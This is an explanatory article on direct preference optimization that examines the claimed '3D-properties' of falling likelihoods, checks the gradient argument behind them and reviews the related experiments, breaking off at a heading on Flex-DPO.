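# The 3D-properties of direct preference optimization: three proposed failure modes and the dispute over their cause

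## What DPO does and what the three properties claim

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to favour the kind of answer people prefer. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model judged better. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and many developers of open models adopted it.

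In June 2024, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argued in *3D-Properties* that DPO has a built-in flaw with three linked parts. Six of the seven researchers worked or interned at Baichuan AI, a Chinese developer of language models; the seventh, Zhijie Deng, was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The "3D" stands for a drastic drop, a degradation and a dispersion, which all concern what happens to the probabilities of responses during training.

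### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. Papers in this field often use "likelihood" for the same quantity.

Let x be a prompt, a⁺ the preferred or *chosen* response, and a⁻ the *rejected* one. The model being trained gives the two responses probabilities π⁺ and π⁻.

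To get from choices to something a computer can optimize, researchers usually borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response has a hidden quality score, its reward r(x, a). The chance that a judge prefers a⁺ to a⁻ is then

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ( r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a reward that is 2 higher gives about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

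The older route from here has three stages. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses. Next they train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses so that its scores fit the recorded preferences; the loss for each pair is −log σ( r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻) ). In the last stage the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the quantity to maximize is the average of

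r(x, a) − β log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ).

Here π(a|x) is the probability of response a under the model in training, and π₀ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could produce strange text that the reward model overrates. Training this way can be unstable, and it takes a lot of computation because the model has to keep generating new responses.

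Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this last optimization problem has an exact solution on paper. The ideal model takes each response's reference probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to 1:

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But turn the equation round to solve for the reward:

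r(x, a) = β log( π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward Z(x) cancels. That leaves a prediction of human preferences with no reward model in it. DPO fits the language model to that prediction directly, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log(π⁺/π₀⁺) − β log(π⁻/π₀⁻) ).

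The symbols π₀⁺ and π₀⁻ are the reference model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Developers often set β to 0.1. Training uses a fixed set of response pairs and two copies of the language model. It doesn't require sampling or training another network first. Rafailov and colleagues reported results that matched or beat PPO.

### Why the loss can improve while both probabilities fall

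Each of the two terms in the loss is a log-ratio, which measures how far the model has moved a response's probability up or down from its reference value, on a logarithmic scale. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Here is a toy case with β = 0.1, in which both responses start at a probability of 0.20.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Gap between log-ratios | Loss |
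|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.592 | 3.91 | 0.517 |
| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.898 | 3.91 | 0.517 |

The two outcomes have the same loss because in both the chosen response ends up 50 times as probable as the rejected one, so someone watching only the loss could not distinguish them. In the bottom row, however, the chosen response has become half as probable as it was, and almost 90% of the probability is on responses that no judge compared. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the loss improves is commonly called *likelihood displacement*.

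A reward model can also shift the rewards of both responses by the same amount without changing its loss. This is harmless because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. DPO shifts probabilities instead, and these must sum to 1, so any total probability lost by the preferred and rejected responses goes to other responses.

This shows only that the loss permits the bad outcome, and it permits the good one just as readily. Yan and colleagues proposed an explanation for why real training runs would drift towards the bottom row of the table.

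### Three observations, and the three properties meant to explain them

They started from three observations in other people's work, which the 2024 version of the paper labels "facts".

The first property is that during DPO training, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both tend to fall, while the probabilities of tokens that appear in neither response rise, as in the table's bottom row. They cited training logs for the fall, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, put online in 2023. They cited a 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO by Shusheng Xu and colleagues for the rise.

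Their second observation, from the same comparison, was that DPO is less stable than PPO and yields worse models. These are two separate claims, because the stability of a training run doesn't determine how good the final model is.

The third concerns where the pairs come from. *On-policy* responses are sampled from the model being trained. *Off-policy* responses come from anywhere else, such as a human writer, another model or an old dataset. The original DPO is off-policy. In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues had suggested that DPO generally does better when both responses in a pair are on-policy.

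To explain all this, Yan and colleagues proposed their 3D-properties:

- *Drastic drop in rejected response likelihood.* The probability of a rejected response changes much faster than that of a chosen one. The name suggests a complaint about the drop itself, but lowering rejected responses is half of what DPO is for. The property is a claim about relative speed.
- *Degradation into response suppression.* As training goes on, DPO gradually stops controlling which way the chosen responses move, until it does little except push the rejected ones down.
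- *Dispersion effect on unseen responses.* The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both gradually fall, and responses outside the dataset become more likely.

The three properties form a chain. The probability of the rejected response collapses first. Once it is close to zero, the training signal on the chosen response fades (this step rests on an argument about the gradient of the loss), so the chosen response's probability drifts, probably downwards. The probability that the pair loses then spreads over responses that nobody rated. On this account, the faster the first step happens, the more severe the other two are. Yan and colleagues explained the third observation the same way. On-policy rejected responses start with a higher probability, so they take longer to get close to zero.

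Dispersion is hard to take literally in real models, because the total probability of unseen responses can hardly rise. A real response of several hundred tokens usually has a minuscule probability, so nearly all the probability lies outside the pair before training begins. In the toy table, by contrast, the pair started with 40% of the probability and could lose much of it. The claim worth testing is about *which* unseen responses gain probability, and whether they are worse than the ones in the data. The shift can also be large at the level of single tokens, where probabilities are not tiny.

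In June 2024, the paper called the second property "degradation into LLM unlearning" and defined it as a decline into "solely unlearning the rejected responses". Yan and colleagues renamed it "degradation into response suppression" in the revision, which is a better name. "Unlearning" normally means deliberately removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. DPO instead makes the model less likely to write the rejected response, and the facts in that response may remain in the model unchanged.

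### The premise about leading models

A claim about industry practice motivated the project. In the 2024 version, Yan and colleagues wrote that few models trained with DPO, or with similar methods that skip the reward model, had performed as well as the best closed models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers reportedly used PPO. They took this as a hint that something was wrong with DPO. The 2025 abstract has a milder claim, that DPO "remains underutilized in state-of-the-art LLMs".

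That premise was soon out of date. In July 2024, a month after the first version, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had tried PPO but chosen DPO, which needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta did add a safeguard against falling probabilities of chosen responses, so it took the first observation seriously. In the next generation, introduced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta moved DPO to a "lightweight" final step after reinforcement learning because it had found that SFT and DPO could over-constrain a model and limit its exploration. Meta claimed that one of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks.

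*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), provides the most useful evidence because it reports scores after every stage of training. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after SFT, 70.7% after DPO, and 72.5% after reinforcement learning, or 78.1% with a longer reinforcement learning run. Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model of the same size, scored 70.9%. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, DPO accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score from 75.8% to 81.9%. DPO lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by about three points, but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss.

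The pairs behind those gains were entirely off-policy. Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses, and a far weaker model, Qwen 3 0.6B, wrote the rejected ones. More SFT on the stronger model's responses made Olmo worse, while DPO on pairs of such responses and bad ones made it better, so the contrast with a rejected response carried useful information that the chosen response alone did not. These results show that off-policy DPO can work, but they don't refute the third observation, because on-policy pairs might have done better still.

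Developers were still using DPO in the autumn of 2026, with mixed results. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of fully open models, describes applying DPO after reinforcement learning, with every stage raising the average score. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers reused Ai2's preference data and at first got a model less accurate than the one they had started from. This resembles the instability Yan and colleagues described, but the same recipe had caused no such trouble in a model with a conventional architecture. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads work among the model's many specialized sub-networks. When it was on during DPO, 54% of tokens went to a different top sub-network than before, compared with 5% when it was off.

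The premise looks better for frontier models. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) outlined how developers trained recent models after pretraining. DPO appears in their outlines for Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but not in those for DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1. Those five feature SFT, reinforcement learning and, in several cases, the distillation of specialist models into a single general one. The outlines are short and could omit a minor DPO stage. Even if none of the five models used DPO, that wouldn't show that its gradients were the reason. Lambert and Timbers traced the newest recipes to the success of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and then to the expense of that method and the conflicts between skills when developers train them all in one run. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published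 full training recipes, so outsiders can't check the comparison that Yan and colleagues began with.

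## The gradient argument and whether it holds

Training improves a model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. The gradient with respect to a quantity is the rate at which the loss changes as that quantity changes. Yan and colleagues based their explanation on the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities, π⁺ and π⁻.

### From the loss to three corollaries

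For a single pair, the model in training affects the loss only through the ratio z = π⁻/π⁺. The reference model contributes a constant, α = (π₀⁺/π₀⁻)^β. With these two symbols the DPO loss becomes

loss = log(1 + αz^β).

Training lowers the loss by making z smaller. To see how each probability matters, differentiate with respect to z, which gives αβz^(β−1)/(1 + αz^β), and multiply by the rate at which z itself changes. That rate is −π⁻/(π⁺)² for the chosen probability and 1/π⁺ for the rejected one. After some tidying:

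∂loss/∂π⁺ = −w/π⁺

∂loss/∂π⁻ = +w/π⁻

where w = β · αz^β/(1 + αz^β).

The shorthand w, added here for clarity, is a positive number smaller than β and has the same value in both lines. Yan and colleagues drew three corollaries, one for each property.

The paper's first result is that the rejected gradient divided by the chosen gradient equals −π⁺/π⁻, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. (The 2024 version left out the minus sign.) Once the chosen response is 300 times as probable as the rejected one, the rejected gradient is 300 times as large in magnitude. Successful training therefore makes the imbalance worse, which is the paper's explanation for the drastic drop in the rejected response's probability.

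The second concerns what happens as π⁻ approaches zero. The two gradients then approach

−αβ(π⁺)^(−β−1)(π⁻)^β and αβ(π⁺)^(−β)(π⁻)^(β−1).

Because β is below 1, the gradient for the chosen response shrinks to zero while the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit. "3D-Properties" gives this as the explanation for the degradation into response suppression.

The third corollary is that the chosen response, with no gradient left to support it, probably becomes less likely too, and the probability lost by both responses goes to unseen ones. In 2024, Yan and colleagues wrote that the chosen response's likelihood would fall "randomly". The revision attributes the fall to the many tokens and patterns that chosen and rejected responses often share.

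The argument is short and assumes nothing about a particular dataset or model, and other researchers have adopted it. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses the same two formulas to explain why both probabilities collapse. *InfoPO* (2025) extends the claim to the model's parameters, arguing that a vanishing π⁻ produces an extremely large gradient and therefore a large parameter update.

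### A toy model with ten responses

Yan and colleagues also built a model small enough that they could track every probability. It is a three-layer neural network that takes in one of 4 prompts, coded by position, and outputs a probability for each of 10 possible responses. Responses 1 to 4 are the chosen ones, each the best answer to one prompt. Responses 5 to 8 are the rejected ones, and responses 9 and 10 never appear in the preference data.

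Yan and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce probabilities set by hand, as a stand-in for pretraining and SFT. They then paired each prompt's best response with another response picked at random, and ran DPO. In the main run, every chosen and rejected response started with a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses became more likely at first, while the rejected ones became less likely. Later the chosen responses also became less likely, and the unseen ones became more likely. Their plots cover 2,000 passes through the data, with a probability scale down to 10^−38 and a gradient scale up to 10^38.

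Next they varied the starting point. A starting probability of 0.12 represented an on-policy response, and 0.02 an off-policy one. The last column below follows because the ten probabilities sum to 1.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Each chosen | Each rejected | Left for the two unseen responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | On-policy | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
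| On-policy | Off-policy | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

In the fully on-policy case, the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability reached the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the rejected responses' head start in probability, which is only a factor of six. Some of the difference may have a simpler cause, shown in the last column. The unseen responses start with 4% of the probability in the first row and 84% in the fourth, so the chosen responses have much more probability to take from them in the fourth, regardless of the gradients.

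Yan and colleagues designed the toy model to exaggerate the effects, which they acknowledged are weaker and harder to see in real models. Developers typically run DPO for a single pass through the data, but Yan and colleagues defended the toy model's repeated training by comparing its responses to tokens, which recur many times in real training data.

The toy run confirms that the probability of chosen responses can rise and then fall under DPO, but it provides much less support for the proposed cause. The formula for the gradient with respect to π⁻ divides by π⁻, so the gradient has to be enormous once π⁻ has collapsed. Plotting the gradient next to the collapse therefore illustrates the formula but doesn't establish that the gradient drove the collapse.

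### The same gradients on another scale

If β = 0.1, the reference probabilities are equal (so α = 1), π⁺ = 0.3 and π⁻ = 0.001, then w is about 0.036. The gradients with respect to the probabilities are very different from those with respect to their logarithms.

| Gradient of the loss with respect to | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −0.12 | +36 |
| Log-probability | −0.036 | +0.036 |

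The 300-fold imbalance appears in the first row but not the second, though the model and the loss are the same in both. The +36 is the change in loss per unit of the rejected response's probability, which is only 0.001. Raising either response's probability by 1% of its current value changes the loss by the same amount, about 0.00036, but in opposite directions.

Training doesn't change probabilities directly, on either scale. It changes the network's parameters, and the probabilities follow. To get the gradient for a parameter θ, multiply the gradient for π⁻ by the rate at which π⁻ responds to θ:

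(w/π⁻) · ∂π⁻/∂θ = (w/π⁻) · π⁻ · ∂log π⁻/∂θ = w · ∂log π⁻/∂θ.

The π⁻ that made the gradient explode cancels. A tiny probability has a huge gradient, but it also barely moves when the parameters do, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The same thing happens on the chosen side, so the full gradient is

−w · (∂log π⁺/∂θ − ∂log π⁻/∂θ).

*Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, had already given this formula, with one weight for both responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives it too, although it is about pathologies in DPO training.

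*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats a simple class of models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features and convert the scores into probabilities. In these models, ∂log π⁻/∂θ is the response's features minus the model's average features. If the features are bounded, the gradient is too, however improbable the response becomes. Deep networks can have large gradients for other reasons, but not because of division by a small π⁻. *InfoPO* leaves out the cancellation when it argues from a vanishing probability to a giant parameter update.

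The second corollary partly holds. The weight w shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely, so the training signal on the chosen response fades. But the signal on the rejected response has the same weight and fades at the same rate. DPO therefore trains less on a pair it has already ranked correctly, rather than switching to suppressing the rejected response. With β = 0.1, the fading is also slow. If π⁻ falls another thousandfold in the example, to 10^−6, w only drops from 0.036 to 0.022, while the gradient with respect to π⁻ climbs from 36 to about 22,000.

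*Direct Preference Optimization* treats this weight as a safeguard, reporting that training without it could cause the language model to degenerate.

### One pair in a single softmax

The cancellation rules out an explosion, but it leaves open which way the chosen response moves. The simplest case to check is a model that makes a single choice among several responses for one prompt. It gives each response i a raw score, or logit, s_i, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

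π_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all responses j).

The denominator is the same for every response, so it drops out of the ratio π⁺/π⁻, and log π⁺ − log π⁻ is simply s⁺ − s⁻. The DPO loss therefore depends on two logits only, and its gradients are

−w for s⁺, +w for s⁻, and 0 for every other response.

The gradients on the chosen and rejected logits are equal and opposite throughout training, even when π⁻ is very small. A training step raises the chosen logit by some amount d, lowers the rejected logit by d, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Here is what a step with d = 0.1 does to the earlier example.

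| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.3000 | 0.3214 | +7.1% |
| Rejected | 0.00100 | 0.00088 | −12.3% |
| All unseen responses | 0.6990 | 0.6777 | −3.0% |

The chosen response gains, and nearly all of its gain comes from the *unseen* responses, which is the opposite of dispersion. The rejected response had almost nothing left to give. For a small step the general rule is that the log-probabilities change by

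- d(1 − π⁺ + π⁻) for the chosen response, which is always positive;
- −d(1 + π⁺ − π⁻) for the rejected response, which is always negative;
- −d(π⁺ − π⁻) for each unseen response.

Unseen responses lose probability whenever the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one (π⁺ > π⁻). They gain only while the rejected response is still more probable, as at the start of the toy run with off-policy chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones. Even then, the probabilities of all unseen responses grow by the same percentage, so the gain isn't random.

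A mild version of the first property holds here. The rejected response's log probability falls a bit under twice as fast as the chosen response's rises, far less than 300 times. This imbalance grows as π⁺ approaches 1 and has less room to rise. In raw probability, however, the chosen response rose about 175 times as much as the rejected one fell.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves the same conclusion using gradients with respect to the model's parameters. The proof covers a model that outputs a single token and starts with equal probability on each of M candidates. In this case, the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have the same length and point partly away from each other, so training raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one.

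### What the toy model's late decline needs

If DPO on one pair in a plain softmax always raises the probability of the chosen response, the toy model's late decline must come from something absent from this case. Common tokens can't cause the decline, because the toy model's responses are single items with no tokens.

The most obvious candidate is the network. In the bare softmax, each prompt could have its own set of logits, but the toy's four prompts share the same later layers. A step that makes response 1 more likely for prompt 1 can also make it more likely for prompt 2, where the best answer is response 2. Whether the chosen responses become more or less likely overall then depends on how these side effects add up over hundreds of training passes.

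When a network computes the logits, training on a single prompt can be enough to lower the probability of the chosen response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) contains a theorem about training on one pair of single-token responses. The model computes each logit from an internal representation of the prompt and a vector for the token. Training changes both, so the logits of unseen tokens also change, and two terms in the resulting formula can lower the chosen response's probability. One of them grows with the similarity between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Neither term involves an exploding gradient. The theorem models training as a continuous process, in effect with infinitely small steps, so the decline doesn't require large steps.

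Large steps could still contribute. They do no harm in the bare softmax, where the chosen response's probability rises however big d is, but in a network the gradient predicts a step's effect only if the step is small. Yan and colleagues trained their language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so steps needn't shrink much as w shrinks. If they also used Adam for the toy, late steps may have been large compared with the gradients. Rounding may matter too, because 10^−38 is about the smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision.

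*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same rise and later fall outside the toy setting, for off-policy DPO, in an analysis of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. In that analysis, single training steps are often enough to explain SFT, but explaining the DPO curve requires adding up influences across examples and epochs. This fits an explanation based on interactions within the network better than one based on the loss for a single pair.

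### From tokens to whole responses

Yan and colleagues did part of this check themselves. In an appendix they worked out the gradients for the logits of individual tokens. Suppose a token in one of the responses has probability p. As π⁻ approaches zero, the gradient on that token's logit approaches

−C(1 − p) in the chosen response and +C(1 − p) in the rejected one,

with C = αβ(π⁺)^(−β)(π⁻)^β. (The printed formulas have the logit in place of p, evidently a slip.) C is the value that w approaches in this limit, and it goes to zero. They concluded that the two gradients are "at the same scale level" and that DPO may not cause numerical instability when a model generates a single token. The passage was already in the version that Yan and colleagues posted in June 2024, so the objection about the choice of variables was in the paper from the beginning.

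They replied that the 3D-properties still affect performance when token probabilities are combined over a whole response. They did not derive this, and the obvious derivation doesn't support it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum of token gradients, all with the same weight w. A response of 500 tokens can have a much larger gradient than one of 5, but length causes that, and it applies to chosen and rejected responses alike.

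A better argument rests on the factor (1 − p). Late in training, a typical chosen token might have a probability of 0.9 and a typical rejected token 0.01. Their factors are then 0.1 and 0.99, so the push on the rejected token's logit is about ten times as strong. This asymmetry is in the direction that Yan and colleagues described, and it could make suppression the larger part of each update. But the push on a rejected token's logit never exceeds w, and the push on the chosen token is weak because that token is already close to certain.

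Common tokens also cannot explain everything that the third corollary attributes to them. If two responses open with the same words, those tokens contribute identical gradients to log π⁺ and log π⁻, which cancel in the subtraction. Overlap can cause problems only after the responses diverge, when the same token appears in two different contexts. The effect then depends on how the network represents those contexts, which the two partial derivatives do not capture.

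### Do reward models escape?

Yan and colleagues argued that methods with a separate reward model avoid the 3D-properties, and that this may account for DPO's weaker results. They differentiated the reward model's loss with respect to the two rewards, r⁺ and r⁻, and got

−1/(1 + e^(r⁺ − r⁻)) and +1/(1 + e^(r⁺ − r⁻)).

These are equal and opposite, so they called the gradients balanced. However, they had taken the reward model's gradients with respect to rewards and DPO's with respect to probabilities. The DPO loss treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward of a response, and in terms of this *implicit reward* it is the same as the reward model's loss. The gradients with respect to reward are therefore identical. In the worked example, the implicit rewards differ by 0.57, and the gradients are −0.36 and +0.36.

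The change of variables also works in reverse. If we describe a reward model by q = e^(r/β) instead of r, with β = 0.1, its loss becomes log(1 + (q⁻/q⁺)^β), which is the formula from the start of the argument with α = 1. The first two corollaries then apply to the reward model, including the gradient that goes to infinity, but this doesn't mean that reward models are broken.

A fair reply is that rewards, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to a fixed value. A reward model can raise the score of one response and leave all the others alone, apart from side effects in its network. *Direct Preference Optimization* states that DPO's implicit rewards must satisfy a constraint, which is that the sum of π₀ · e^(r/β) over all responses equals 1. If the implicit reward of one response goes up, that of some other response has to come down. This difference concerns unseen responses, as the dispersion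 claim does, but it comes from the constraint and not from unbalanced gradients.

The comparison also leaves out the PPO stage, which comes after reward-model training and changes probabilities just as DPO does. In 2024, Yan and colleagues claimed the "non-existence" of the 3D-properties in PPO-based training, but their derivation covered only the reward model. The revised paper refers to "RM-based alignment" instead and defends the narrower analysis by arguing that a reward model's quality partly indicates how good the final language model will be.

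Separate reward models have an advantage that balanced gradients can't explain. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with implicit reward models that used the same data, loss and underlying language model and differed only in how they computed the reward. The implicit reward models tended to generalize worse, especially to data unlike their training set. Razin and colleagues traced the gap mainly to a heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens.

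## What the language-model experiments and the proposed fixes show

Yan and colleagues tested the argument on two real language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B. They expected on-policy pairs to work best because the likelihood of the rejected responses should fall more slowly.

### Four mixtures of training pairs

The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For the on-policy responses, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4, given the reference solution, picked the best and the worst. Dropping problems whose answers were all good or all bad left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy chosen responses were MATH's reference solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. Pairing each source of chosen responses with each source of rejected ones gives four mixtures.

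After the models had one pass of DPO with β = 0.1, GPT-4 graded their answers to 2,000 MATH test problems and to 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, a Chinese benchmark that was not used in training. A score of 5 required a correct answer with correct working, and a 4 meant a correct answer with missing or rambling working. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that scored 5, then the percentage that scored 4 or 5.

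| Chosen | Rejected | 13B, MATH | 33B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 6.0 / 12.2 | 25.7 / 36.5 | 46.3 / 58.8 | 79.5 / 84.4 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 7.9 / 14.4 | 29.9 / 37.5 | 52.8 / 64.6 | 80.2 / 86.6 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 4.8 / 9.2 | 29.2 / 36.6 | 47.9 / 61.8 | 72.2 / 79.0 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 4.3 / 12.8 | 28.2 / 37.3 | 41.2 / 57.0 | 74.8 / 84.9 |
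| Off-policy | Off-policy | 3.2 / 9.3 | 28.6 / 38.1 | 39.5 / 52.9 | 80.2 / 85.8 |

The paper's main table averages the two tests, but its 13B averages can be reproduced only by swapping the sizes of the two test sets. This error matters for only one comparison. It makes training on off-policy chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones look slightly better than the starting model (32.9% against 32.2% with full marks), when the correct weights make it slightly worse (19.8% against 20.1%).

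For the 13B model, fully on-policy data was clearly best. It was the only mixture that improved all four scores, and the mixtures ranked by full marks in the order the theory predicts.

The 33B results are much less clear. A percentage p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1 point for the 33B model on MATH, and about 1.4 points for the difference between two runs. On MATH, the four mixtures are within 1.7 points of each other on full marks, and all of them beat the starting model. Fully off-policy data ties with fully on-policy data on SuperCLUE's full marks and is slightly ahead on MATH's looser measure. The only large effect is on SuperCLUE, where the two half-and-half mixtures lowered the share of full marks by 7.3 and 4.7 points. The worse of the two had on-policy rejected responses, which should have protected the model. Yan and colleagues concluded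 that mixing in any off-policy data weakens DPO, but the 33B model did about as well with only off-policy data as with only on-policy data.

The 13B evidence has a different problem, because its "on-policy" data came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues reused that model's answers because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good ones. They argued, citing measured probabilities, that the two models write nearly identically distributed text because they share training data. But the 33B model gave its own chosen answers an average log-probability of −0.36 per token, while the 13B model gave them −0.92. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40. The 13B model did find the answers more probable than the reference solutions, which averaged −1.68. But the 33B model was also far better at mathematics, with a full-mark rate of 25.7% on MATH against 6.0% for the 13B model.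 The clearest result in favour of on-policy data could therefore reflect a weak model learning from a stronger, related one.

### Source or quality?

The four mixtures differ in how the rejected responses were chosen as well as in where the responses came from. GPT-4 picked each on-policy rejected response as the worst of eight, whereas the off-policy ones were whatever a weaker model wrote. GPT-4 also graded the tests, so a model trained on the on-policy pairs could have learned GPT-4's preferences.

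Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, collected five responses per prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. They mainly measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% when they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response from second-worst to best. It stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response.

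To check whether a wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses explained the first result, Pan and colleagues varied the gap and the quality of the chosen responses separately. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

On-policy data still helped. Replacing 10% of the data with on-policy responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further improvement. Pan and colleagues did not test larger shares, citing reports that too much on-policy data makes training unstable.

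This makes quality a serious confounder in the Baichuan experiments, but it doesn't fully account for their results. MATH's reference solutions are correct but did not make excellent chosen responses for the 13B model, so correctness is not all that matters. Separating the effect of source from that of quality would require on-policy and off-policy responses of matched quality, which neither study has across all four mixtures.

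Pan and colleagues also proved a result about a setup similar to one of the mixtures, in which the chosen responses are fixed and high-quality while the rejected ones are continually resampled from the model. For small β, DPO then nearly reduces to SFT on the chosen responses plus a mild penalty for drifting from the reference model. This is because lowering the probability of the model's own samples, each as often as it occurs, has no net effect to a first approximation. In their experiments the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset. The result depends on the rejected responses being ordinary samples from the model itself. They were not in Olmo 3, where DPO helped and further SFT did harm.

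### How the likelihoods moved

Yan and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of both kinds of response before and after training. Subtracting one from the other gives these changes:

| Chosen | Rejected | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | On-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
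| On-policy | Off-policy | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Per-token changes add up, so a change of −0.050 per token makes a 300-token response about three million times less probable, while a change of −0.003 roughly halves its probability.

Rejected responses became less probable in all eight runs, as intended. Their probabilities usually changed more than those of the chosen responses, which fits the first property. But when the 33B model was trained on off-policy chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones, the probabilities of the chosen responses changed twice as much as those of the rejected ones. This mixture is the closest to the arrangement in which DPO approximates SFT.

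The results for the chosen responses fit the theory poorly. These responses became less probable only with fully on-policy data, which gave the best results overall, and more probable in the other six runs, including every run that made a model worse. The joint fall that the third property describes therefore happened only in runs that improved the models, and a fall in the probability of the chosen responses did not cause the damage to the 13B model in the other mixtures.

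Such a fall is expected with on-policy data, because the average of log(π/π₀) over responses sampled from the reference model π₀ is −KL(π₀‖π). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so any change to the model, good or bad, makes its old samples less probable on average. *From r to Q* (2024) applies this identity to reference models fine-tuned on the chosen responses, and concludes that the likelihood of those responses should decrease during DPO. In its experiments, the implicit rewards of both responses fell when SFT came first, and showed little trend without it. The identity doesn't hold exactly for the Baichuan runs, because GPT-4 selected the best and worst answers, and the 13B model hadn't written them. But it means that a falling likelihood doesn't by itself show that something is wrong.

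Yan and colleagues put more weight on how fast the likelihood of the rejected responses declines. They attributed the success of fully on-policy data to its having the slowest decline. The other three mixtures don't fit this pattern. Among them, the 13B model's rejected responses declined fastest with off-policy chosen and on-policy rejected responses, yet that mixture had the most full marks on both tests. The fully off-policy mixture had the slowest decline and the fewest full marks. A slow decline may also just mean that the chosen and rejected responses are alike. When both come from the same model, they share a style, and training that lowers the likelihood of one tends to lower that of the other.

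### Flex-DPO

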